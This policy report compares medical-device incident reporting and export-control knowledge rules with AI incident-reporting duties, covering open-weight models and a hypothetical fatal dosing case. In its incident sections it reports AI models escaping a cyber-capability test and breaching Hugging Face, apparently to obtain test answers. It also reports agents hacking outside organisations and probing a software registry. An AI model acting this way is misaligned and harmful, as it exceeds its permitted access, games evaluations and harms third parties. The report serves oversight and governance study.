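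Importers and distributors must immediately forward complaints and reports of suspected incidents to the manufacturer. They also keep a register of complaints, recalls and devices that don't meet the rules. The Regulation requires member states to encourage health professionals, users and patients to report suspected serious incidents to the authorities, which then make sure the manufacturer hears about them. The Regulation itself doesn't oblige hospitals to make these reports.

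### How well reporting works

Many people who see problems with devices never report them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals, in which about 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device but only about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from overlapping but different groups of studies, whose results varied widely, so they can't give a precise rate of under-reporting. Health professionals are trained and often work in places with a reporting procedure, so an AI developer that relies on the public to report faults should probably expect to hear about a smaller share.

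Manufacturers supply more than 95% of the reports in FDA's database, according to Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. Some of those reports begin with a hospital telling the manufacturer about an injury, so hospitals contribute to more reports than they submit themselves. FDA's understanding of device safety still depends heavily on how well manufacturers do their job.

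The best evidence on this is a study in the medical journal *The BMJ*, summarised in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. For each of the 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, the study compared the date the manufacturer said it was notified of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

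| Time from notification to FDA's receipt of the report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports were definitely late, and 1,004 of these concerned deaths. The more widely quoted figure of over 1.2 million also includes reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about the highest-risk class of devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about the lowest-risk class.

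Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so FDA could fix much of the problem by pursuing a few companies. The study couldn't establish why the reports were late. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) mentions two explanations from the researchers. Manufacturers may have withheld reports, or they may have needed time to verify what happened. The second explanation would be a reason to allow short initial reports that the company can complete later, as both American and European rules already do.

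Researchers could measure how late reports were only because each report should include the date the manufacturer received the information. They had no comparable way to count events that manufacturers never reported. An editorial published with the study argues that device safety needs active surveillance, using data from routine health care. In AI, the closest equivalent would be for API providers and hosting companies to analyze logs.

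Manufacturers also often do not examine the device after a report. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that they had evaluated the device in only 37% of the 5.1 million adverse events reported from 2015 to 2019. Just 215 reports from that period fell under product codes for software that is itself a medical device.

### What happened with AI-enabled devices

The medical device system already covers some AI products. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two types of product, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. This doesn't show that they were the worst products, because their makers may have been more diligent about reporting, and the database doesn't record how often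 anyone uses a device.

None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general. A duty to ask the initial reporter for missing facts achieves little if that person won't reply. Manufacturers sometimes tried to fill the gaps and failed. The maker of the glucose monitor, which people use at home, wrote in one report that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff. In another, it said it had tried several times to reach the user and received no answer.

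The categories also fit the events poorly. Neither of the two death reports in the database linked the device to the death. One manufacturer reported a patient's false negative on a heart test as an injury, but concluded after investigating that a human analyst was at fault, not the software.

A more basic difficulty is that some AI faults don't show up in any single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may be working correctly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly too high. A doctor who sees only one of those patients would have no fault to report. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes to training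 data and conditions of use, and check how their devices perform across groups of patients.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than for other devices that went through the same approval route. AI devices may be safer, or their faults may be harder to notice. Since more devices had been recalled than had reported adverse events, manufacturers must have discovered some faults in other ways.

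### How far the comparison with AI holds

American rules define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its specifications or to perform as intended. Malfunctions are much harder to define for a general-purpose model, which may be used for tax returns, poetry and chemistry homework. An AI rule limited to deaths and serious injuries would avoid this problem but lose most of the early warnings, since malfunctions made up about 65% of the reports in the *BMJ* study.

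The most similar situation in medicine is off-label use, where a doctor uses a device for a purpose that its label doesn't mention. The manufacturer may never have tested the device for that purpose, but the American duty to report deaths and serious injuries still applies. The duty also covers harm from user error. By the same logic, an AI developer that learns its model has seriously hurt someone shouldn't be able to ignore the report just because it never intended that use.

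Off-label use of a medical device usually involves a doctor who wants the patient to get better. In contrast, someone who uses a model to write ransomware won't tell the developer how well it worked, and the victims may not know a model was involved. Device-style reporting therefore suits accidents much better than deliberate misuse.

A base model can also resemble a component. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a component supplier counts as a manufacturer only if the part is itself a device, ready for use and sold to be used as is. A company that makes insulin pumps has to report to FDA, but its battery supplier generally does not. By this analogy, Z.ai would have a manufacturer's duties when people use GLM-5.3 through its own service, but a firm that builds the downloaded weights into a product would have those duties for that product.

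This puts the duty on the firm that knows its product and its customers. But it would work badly if fifty firms built products on GLM-5.3 and each dismissed a single complaint about the same fault as a one-off, without telling Z.ai. The American reporting rules don't require a device manufacturer to tell its component suppliers about an incident. An AI version of these rules would need to add that duty, much as the EU requires importers and distributors to forward complaints to the manufacturer.

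## When should an AI developer have to report an incident?

A medical device maker's reporting deadline starts when an employee hears that the company's product may have hurt someone. Most incident-reporting rules for AI similarly set a deadline that runs from when the developer learns of the incident. A developer that can't see how people use its model can still obey such a rule, but if nobody tells it about an incident, it has nothing to report, and the regulator may never find out.

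### The rules in the EU and the United States

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their AI agents break out of a test and attack outside systems. The main reporting rules come from the EU and three US states.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Applies |
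| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | No practical effect yet |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable kind | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Applies |
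| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Applies from the start of 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | State authorities | Applies from the start of 2027 |

None of these rules makes a model hub report incidents involving models that other people upload.

Article 55 sets no number of days, so the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills the gap for developers that sign it. Its Commitment 9 gives these limits for a first report:

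- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

Each time limit runs from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough, even without proof.

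The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence and the developer's response. Developers only have to provide this to the "best of their knowledge", and they record what they don't yet know. They update the report at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final version must include an analysis of the cause, with the inputs that people gave the model. A developer that released its model's weights openly may never obtain those inputs, but it can still comply by reporting what the hospital or company involved was willing to share, because the "best of their knowledge" standard applies to the final version too.

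The Code also lists ways for developers to find out about incidents, including reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It says developers should make reporting easier for users, downstream modifiers and firms that build on the model by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". The words "if available" weaken the measure considerably. A direct channel should be compulsory for open-weight releasers, because they rely on such reports.

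Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The developer of the model inside the system has no duty under Article 73 unless it also provides the system. The provider must report once it establishes that its system caused the incident or reasonably could have. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the provider can send an incomplete report first.

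In 2025, the European Commission expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others. Article 73 is unlikely to lead to any reports before those dates because it covers only high-risk systems.

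The American state laws are already in force or soon will be, but they apply to far fewer events. SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
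- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Fischer and Presta say that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it.

This list suits developers that keep their weights private. Weight theft is not a relevant incident when anyone can download the model. If a downloaded copy escaped its user's control, the developer that released it would not see this happen. The developer would hear about a disaster that killed 50 people, but might not learn for months that its model was involved.

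### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, apparently to find the answers to the test. Both companies and the press have published enough to reconstruct who knew what.

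| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | The models compromise part of Hugging Face's infrastructure |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says that it has told law enforcement |
| 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI concludes that its models were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its security team had stopped it and begun to reconstruct it before OpenAI got in touch, according to OpenAI (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the team eventually reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. But the team couldn't tell whose model was behind them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes the July 16 announcement as attributing the attack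 to an autonomous agent without naming a culprit. Hugging Face could therefore report a crime to the police, but it couldn't have told a regulator which developer to question.

OpenAI ran the models on its own systems and held its own records, so it had about as good a view of their use as any developer can have. It still took until July 20 to connect them to the intrusion, a week after the intrusion ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI later wrote in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Under the Code, which OpenAI has signed, the five-day limit for reporting a cyberattack would run from July 20 to July 25. A rule based on constructive knowledge, meaning what a reasonable company would have found out, might have started that period earlier.

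OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is also investigating Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold.

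Lawyers disagree about whether the EU duty covered the breach. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Fischer and Presta suggest that the breach arguably led to none of them. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The Code's five-day limit doesn't settle the question either, because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions.

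Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that the duty may not cover future ones. A future incident might not meet the definition, since a model could break into a company and read its files without causing any of the four outcomes, or it might fall under an exemption for testing. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that even this breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts tests that take place before a model reaches the market.

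The exemption may fit this case less well than it seems to, because OpenAI described only one of the two models as pre-release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol. If the next breach involves only an unreleased model, its developer will have a better argument for not reporting it. Exempting such a breach would be hard to justify on safety grounds, since Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not customers could buy the model responsible.

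OpenAI already seems to interpret the duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed no formal report about an episode in May 2026, when its agents used RubyGems, an online registry of software. Independent researchers revealed the episode in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this, and that the agents had done harmless tasks and retrieved public information. The company also didn't report a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into a makeshift message board. These may not have been serious incidents under the Act, but a regulator has little chance to judge that for itself if it learns of them from the press.

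A bill in the US Congress would leave a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and cited it as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only for events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach happened during a structured test, so OpenAI wouldn't have had to report it. The bill was drafted before the breach became public, which probably explains why it doesn't cover the incident its sponsors cited.

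### A fatal dosing answer by three routes

Suppose a small software firm sells clinics an assistant that answers questions about drug doses. On September 4, 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules should already apply, the assistant tells a nurse in an EU clinic to give ten times the correct dose, and the patient dies. On September 11, the clinic works out that the assistant was involved and tells the firm the same day.

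The firm built the product, so it has to report the death to the national authority by September 21. Its assistant is probably a medical device, and Article 73 leaves most device incidents to device law, but both sets of rules allow ten days to report a death. The deadline is the same however the firm gets its model.

The model's developer has a separate duty under Article 55. If the developer has signed the Code and its model falls in the systemic-risk class, whether and when it must report depends heavily on the route.

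If the model is accessed by API, the prompt passed through the developer's servers on September 4, and the developer may still have it in its logs. But the log contains only a question about a drug and a wrong answer, and doesn't mention a death. The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement on September 14, when the firm sends it the details, so its report is due on September 24. If it keeps logs for 30 days, it can look up the exchange until early October. If the clinic had taken six weeks to investigate, the log would have been deleted by then. Under zero data retention, the developer would have no log and would need the firm's copy.

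If the firm uses an open-weight model through a hosting company, it complains to the host on September 14. The host has the prompt but isn't the model's developer, so neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires it to report. If the host forwards the complaint on September 25, the developer's report is due on October 5. If the host treats the complaint as a customer-service matter and refunds the firm, the developer's reporting period never begins.

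**As a fine-tuned download.** The firm runs a version of the model on its own servers. Someone known only by a username fine-tuned that version and posted it on a model hub. The firm has every record but no obvious person to send them to. It leaves a message on the model's page and gets no reply. The original developer first learns of the death on November 20, from a newspaper article that names its model. It would never have had to report without that article, but now it has until November 30 to do so.

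| | API | Hosting company | Fine-tuned download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have the prompt | The developer and the firm | The host and the firm | The firm |
| How the developer learns of the death | From the firm, September 14 | From the host, September 25, or not at all | From a newspaper, November 20, or not at all |
| Firm's report due | September 21 | September 21 | September 21 |
| Developer's report due | September 24 | October 5, or never | November 30, or never |

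In the third case, the developer might also argue that a stranger's altered version is no longer its model. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines "model" to include versions fine-tuned for different purposes, but doesn't specify who must have done the fine-tuning. The person who did it would have duties under Article 55 only if they became the provider of a systemic-risk model, and ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to make them one.

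The three American laws wouldn't require a report on any route, because a wrong dose isn't a loss of control and one death falls far short of what they count as a catastrophe. If the clinic had blamed the nurse without looking at the assistant's answer, none of these rules would require anyone to report anything about the AI.

### Reports from deployers and users

The dosing example shows that the forwarding duty from EU device law would be useful here. Lawmakers could require hosting companies, and firms that build products on a model, to pass reports of serious harm to the model's developer. A host could easily comply by emailing these reports, and an inspector could check by comparing the host's complaint file with the developer's. Where a model has no identifiable developer, as with the anonymous fine-tune, the report could go to the regulator.

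Requiring ordinary users to report incidents would make less sense, because a patient or nurse often can't tell which model a product contains, and a regulator could hardly check whether millions of people had reported what they saw. Giving users somewhere to complain is better. SB 53 already requires California's Office of Emergency Services to take reports from the public as well as from developers. For such reports to reach the right company, product makers would need to disclose which model each product runs on.

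Even a company that is willing to report an incident may do it badly. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month to inform the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before it finished its investigation. If a rule had set a short deadline, named a recipient and allowed incomplete reports, the company would have known what to do.

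### Near misses and independent investigation

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the research institute GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and a company's internal use. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The Code doesn't require developers to report a near miss by itself, but they must include it in an incident report if it seems connected to the incident. Some near misses may also require a developer to reassess its safety framework.

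One argument for requiring developers to report near misses too is that they are more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses. If OpenAI's models had reached the internet in July without attacking anyone, other developers would still have wanted to know how they got out. Near misses are embarrassing, so companies will probably be more open about them if the regulator keeps the reports confidential. But the public would then have to trust the regulator to act on the reports, so the regulator would need to publish at least the general lessons.

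OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes a voluntary alternative. In September 2026, the company announced a process for tracking and disclosing unexpected or concerning model behavior, and published six reports covering the previous six months. The reports give outsiders information that no law would have required. But OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and a company under commercial pressure could stop publishing at any time.

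Requiring developers to report near misses would produce few reports from those who release open-weight models, because they don't see failed attempts to misuse downloaded copies. Regulators would have to interpret the counts carefully. If Z.ai reported 200 near misses from its API and none from copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's machines, the downloaded copies could look safer only because nobody was monitoring them.

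GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious enough cases. EU rules don't require such investigations, and they don't require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach. GovAI considers such voluntary investigations useful but says that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. It also proposes rules on what data developers must preserve and more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something, both of which would help any investigator. With a more reliable way to trace the agent, Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI days earlier.

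Someone investigating an incident involving a downloaded model would depend on whoever ran the model for data. In the dosing example, that is the software firm, so a duty to preserve data would have to cover product makers as well as developers.

### Flaw disclosure and shared databases

In third-party flaw disclosure, outside researchers tell a developer about a weakness, ideally before anyone gets hurt. Regulators shouldn't rely on companies alone, since the RubyGems episode became public through outsiders. Third-party disclosure suits open-weight models particularly well because researchers can test the same files everyone else uses, without the developer's permission or an account the developer could close.

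Deciding what should happen after the developer receives the report is harder. An API provider can fix its model first and let the researcher publish afterwards. With open weights, old copies keep the flaw, so publication may help attackers for years, but keeping quiet would leave people running those copies unaware of the danger. If the flaw is something like bad dosing advice, the developer should warn people quickly, since few attackers would benefit. If it is a simple way to make the model produce weapons instructions, the developer has a better reason to tell hosting companies and the regulator privately and to publish only what users need to protect themselves.

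Shared databases could collect the complaints about a model that now go to many separate hosts and product makers. But each entry would need to record the exact version of the model, and many users of altered copies won't know which version they are using.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, and the European Commission wants its Article 73 rules to align with it. The monitor can publish quickly. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) appeared on the day OpenAI came forward, but its summary is AI-generated and carries a warning not to treat it as the official view of the OECD or its members. The entry also counts the compromise of Hugging Face's infrastructure as a disruption, whereas the EU's definition requires a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Databases that define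 incidents differently can give very different counts of the same events.

No single incident-reporting scheme serves every purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) observes that existing proposals differ, and even conflict, in their designs and goals. A regulator that wants to stop an attack in progress needs a fast, compulsory report from whoever can shut the model down. A regulator that wants to learn why AI dosing assistants fail needs many small reports from clinics, and can wait a month for them.

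### Over-reporting and admission of fault

Companies that face penalties for failing to report an incident may report everything, and the regulator may then overlook the few cases that matter. Vague definitions make this worse. DLA Piper notes that industry has widely criticized the AI Act's terms, many of which are undefined or only loosely described. One accident may also trigger duties under several EU laws, so a firm could spend the first days of a crisis filling in forms for different authorities.

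The EU has tried to limit this. According to A&O Shearman, another law firm, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 treats an infringement of fundamental rights as reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale. The guidance also explains how the Act reduces overlap with other reporting rules. Under the Code, a developer can combine similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the first.

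The objection about over-reporting is strongest against near-miss reporting with short deadlines, because a large API provider could find thousands of borderline cases a week. The provider could instead summarize these cases every three months, and immediately report only grave harm and models that break out of their controls. The objection is weaker for developers who release open weights, because they hear of so few incidents that a regulator is much more likely to receive too few reports from them than too many.

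Companies also worry that a report will look like a confession. Signatories to the Code recognise that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and American device law contains a similar rule. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, compares this to data breach notification under EU privacy law, where a report doesn't automatically lead to sanctions. It adds that nobody yet knows whether the principle will hold in practice.

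The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives early warning and accountability as two purposes of reporting, but these can conflict. A company gives the earliest warning when it feels safe to admit that something may have gone wrong, and it won't feel safe if the regulator uses its reports to hold it accountable. OpenAI was investigated after it reported the Hugging Face breach. Other companies may conclude that they should say less, although the breach was already public and the AI Office would probably have asked questions even without a report.

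GovAI proposes a trial of safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. A regulator could promise not to fine a company solely on the evidence of its early report, but still penalise conduct it proved in other ways. It could also refuse protection to companies that report only after a journalist calls. According to Fischer and Presta, for example, Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

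A safe harbour shouldn't prevent victims from suing. In the dosing example, the patient's family would have a claim because of the wrong dose, whether or not anyone reported it. The safe harbour should also protect other companies involved, not just developers. The software firm and the hosting company know more about that death than the developer does, and they have just as much reason to fear that a report will end up in court.

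## What does export law expect of sellers who cannot follow their goods?

A company that sells an industrial laser abroad can't see how the buyer uses it. Export law addresses this problem mainly before the sale, while device law addresses a similar one mainly afterward. The seller must look for warning signs, and the government can intervene when it has information that the seller lacks.

Cremean (2026) defines American export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The main rules for dual-use items are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Some items are on a control list and need a licence for certain destinations. Many ordinary products need one only in certain circumstances, such as when the exporter knows that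 the buyer will use them to build missiles. These "catch-all" controls depend on what the exporter knows, so when they apply depends heavily on how the law defines knowledge.

### What counts as knowledge

Under BIS's definition, an exporter has knowledge of a circumstance if it knows that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, or if it is aware of a high probability that the circumstance exists or will occur. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that the exporter consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning others.

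Suppose a firm is about to ship pumps to a trading company when the buyer mentions a missile factory in an email to a salesman. If the salesman reads the email and ships the pumps anyway, he has consciously disregarded a fact. If his manager tells him to delete the buyer's emails unread because she fears what is in them, that is wilful avoidance. Either way, the firm can't defend itself by saying nobody told it outright where the pumps were going.

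According to NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, the "high probability" test has been part of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act since 1988 and helps prosecutors pursue companies that pay bribes through agents. BIS's export regulations have included it since 1996.

This standard falls between actual and constructive knowledge. It covers a firm that suspected the truth and avoided finding out. But it still depends on what the firm was aware of, so its wording doesn't clearly cover a firm that was careless and never suspected anything.

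### Red flags and self-blinding

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* gives exporters "know your customer" guidance under this standard. An exporter should look for red flags, which are abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper user, use or destination. If it finds none, it can generally rely on what the customer has told it and has no duty to investigate further. It must ask questions about any red flag it does find, and the sale can go ahead if the answers explain it. Otherwise, the exporter should either drop the sale or give BIS the information, for example by applying for a licence.

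The guidance lists many warning signs, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer turning down installation and training that buyers normally want, or a customer naming a freight forwarder as the final destination. Most of these signs appear before a sale, but a few can appear afterwards. If a customer asks for maintenance on a machine that somebody has altered for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence, the seller has to resolve the matter before helping.

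The guidance also tells companies not to "self-blind", or cut off information that would normally reach them. For example, a firm shouldn't tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want the product for. A policy of avoiding bad news doesn't protect a company from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, as in device law.

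An API provider could follow rules like these. If a customer registers as a florist and then sends thousands of requests about the control systems of power stations, the mismatch is as obvious as the bakery's lasers. It is less clear when the provider would count as knowing about the mismatch. The prompts reach the company in the normal course of business, but no employee reads most of them, so an AI version of the rule would need to settle whether a company knows what is in a log that only its software has processed. A reasonable answer would be that the company knows what its filters have flagged, and that switching off a filter to avoid the flags is self-blinding.

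Zero data retention is harder to judge because providers with identical technical settings may have chosen them for different reasons. A provider that agrees not to store a hospital's prompts, because the hospital wants to protect its patients, has a legitimate reason to know less. One that deletes its logs because its lawyers are worried about them is deliberately avoiding knowledge, like the manager with the unread emails. An investigator would have to look at why the company chose its settings.

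An open-weight releaser would rarely see a red flag unless a user made contact, because a download involves no order form or conversation. If a weapons laboratory asked Z.ai for paid help with the laboratory's altered copy of GLM-5.3, Z.ai would be in the same position as the seller asked to maintain an altered machine. The ban on self-blinding stops a company from shutting out information that already reaches it, but doesn't clearly require the company to create a new source of information, which a releaser would need.

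### Statements, letters and government checks

Sellers often ask the buyer for an end-use statement, a signed declaration of who will use the product and what for. Under BIS's guidance, the seller may repeat the customer's claims in its own export documents unless a red flag obliges it to verify them. A buyer can lie in the statement, but it still has some value because it commits the buyer to an account that officials can later compare with the facts.

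The government sometimes knows, perhaps from intelligence, about a risk that even a careful seller could not discover. BIS can then send an "is informed" letter telling a company that it needs a licence for specific exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes one provision that allows this, which covers items that present an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The letter gives the company the knowledge it lacked, so it can no longer plead ignorance.

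The government can also check on goods that the seller can't follow. BIS's *Part 734* refers to the Commerce Secretary's authority to carry out checks abroad before granting a licence and to verify shipments after delivery. An official can visit a factory and see whether the laser is there. A visit would reveal much less about a downloaded model, because the official might find a copy on a server but couldn't tell how many other copies people had made from it.

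### The EU's catch-all rules

The EU's dual-use law, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, has comparable rules for items not on its control list. Article 4 covers uses connected with weapons of mass destruction, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods that were exported without permission. Article 5 covers cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.

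| What the exporter has | United States | EU, Articles 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A warning from the authorities | It needs a licence for the exports the letter describes | It needs an authorisation |
| Knowledge of a forbidden use | It needs a licence | It must notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs an authorisation |
| Grounds for suspicion | It must resolve the red flag first | It needs an authorisation if national law says so |

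The EU rules apply when an exporter "is aware" of the intended use, but neither article explicitly covers companies that wilfully avoid finding out. The American regulations are clearer because their definition of knowledge covers such companies. Article 5 of the EU rules refers to what the exporter is aware of "according to its due diligence findings". Read literally, this wording would leave a company that did no due diligence with no findings and nothing to report. The Commission rejects this reading in its 2024 guidelines on cyber-surveillance exports and expects exporters to take steps to inform themselves.

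Under the EU's approach, an exporter that learns of a forbidden use reports it and the authorities decide what should happen. A small AI company with poor information might find that easier than judging for itself whether a customer's project threatens national security. But Article 5 would seldom apply to a general-purpose model, because it covers only cyber-surveillance items, which the Regulation defines as products specially designed for covert surveillance of people.

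### Published information and the encryption notice

American export law largely exempts published material. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the Export Administration Regulations once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on a public website is enough. A researcher who posts a paper on laser design therefore has no duty to find out who reads it or to keep it from readers in an embargoed country.

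Openly downloadable weights appear to fit this exclusion. A gated release may not, because the developer restricts dissemination by approving each applicant and forbidding them to pass the files on. Export law could then apply stricter rules to a developer that checks its recipients than to one that lets anybody download the files.

The exclusion has exceptions for files that regulators consider especially risky. Software ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to produce a gun remains subject to the EAR even when someone posts it online. BIS could try to write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models. Anyone posting them would then need a licence, which the government could refuse before the weights spread. The government might face a constitutional challenge, since in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption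 source code. Courts need not treat model weights the same way, because people don't read them as they read code.

Encryption is the other exception, and BIS regulates it less strictly. According to BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, publicly available encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the publisher must sometimes send a notice first. Since 2021, the notice has been required only for code that uses "non-standard cryptography", meaning proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains that code using standard, publicly available methods needs no email notice.

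To give notice, the publisher emails either a link to the code or a copy of it to BIS and a second government address. A publisher that sends a link has to write again only if the link changes, not each time it updates the code. The publisher never has to report who downloaded the code.

This duty makes sense for publishers who can't see their users, because they know what they have posted and can send an email, and BIS can search its inbox for it. But the notice does little more than inform the government that the code exists. An equivalent for open-weight models could require the releaser to send a regulator the model's location, its hash and the name of someone to contact. That wouldn't stop anyone from misusing the model, but it would have helped in the dosing example in the previous section, where nobody knew whom to tell about the anonymous fine-tune.

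BIS asks more of people who put certain encryption products online without making them fully public. Part 734 says that their precautions should include the following:

- checking the address of systems abroad, except in a few allied countries, to make sure that it doesn't belong to a foreign government
- telling each recipient that export controls apply to the software
- making each recipient confirm that it isn't for a government user.

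A download site can run these checks automatically, and an inspector can test them by trying to download a file. They are also easy to get around, since a government employee can use a private connection and tick the box. In all these cases, the legal requirements apply at the moment of publication or transfer, and the publisher doesn't have to police what readers do next.

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

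The Biden administration tried to bring model weights under export control with its rule of January 13, 2025, often called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the rule covered advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models, but excluded models whose weights were publicly available.

For closed models, the rule could apply even to covered weights that companies produced abroad in facilities using advanced American chips, including fine-tuned and quantized versions. BIS also added a red flag for cloud companies. If a customer headquartered abroad rented computing power to train a covered model, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. The responsibility for asking thus fell to a company that knew its customer and could refuse the job.

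The essay describes a paradox in controlling closed weights but not open ones. Excluding open weights makes more sense as a matter of enforcement, since a licence requirement can't retrieve files already on thousands of computers. But the exclusion also left the next open release uncontrolled, even though its developer could still hold it back.

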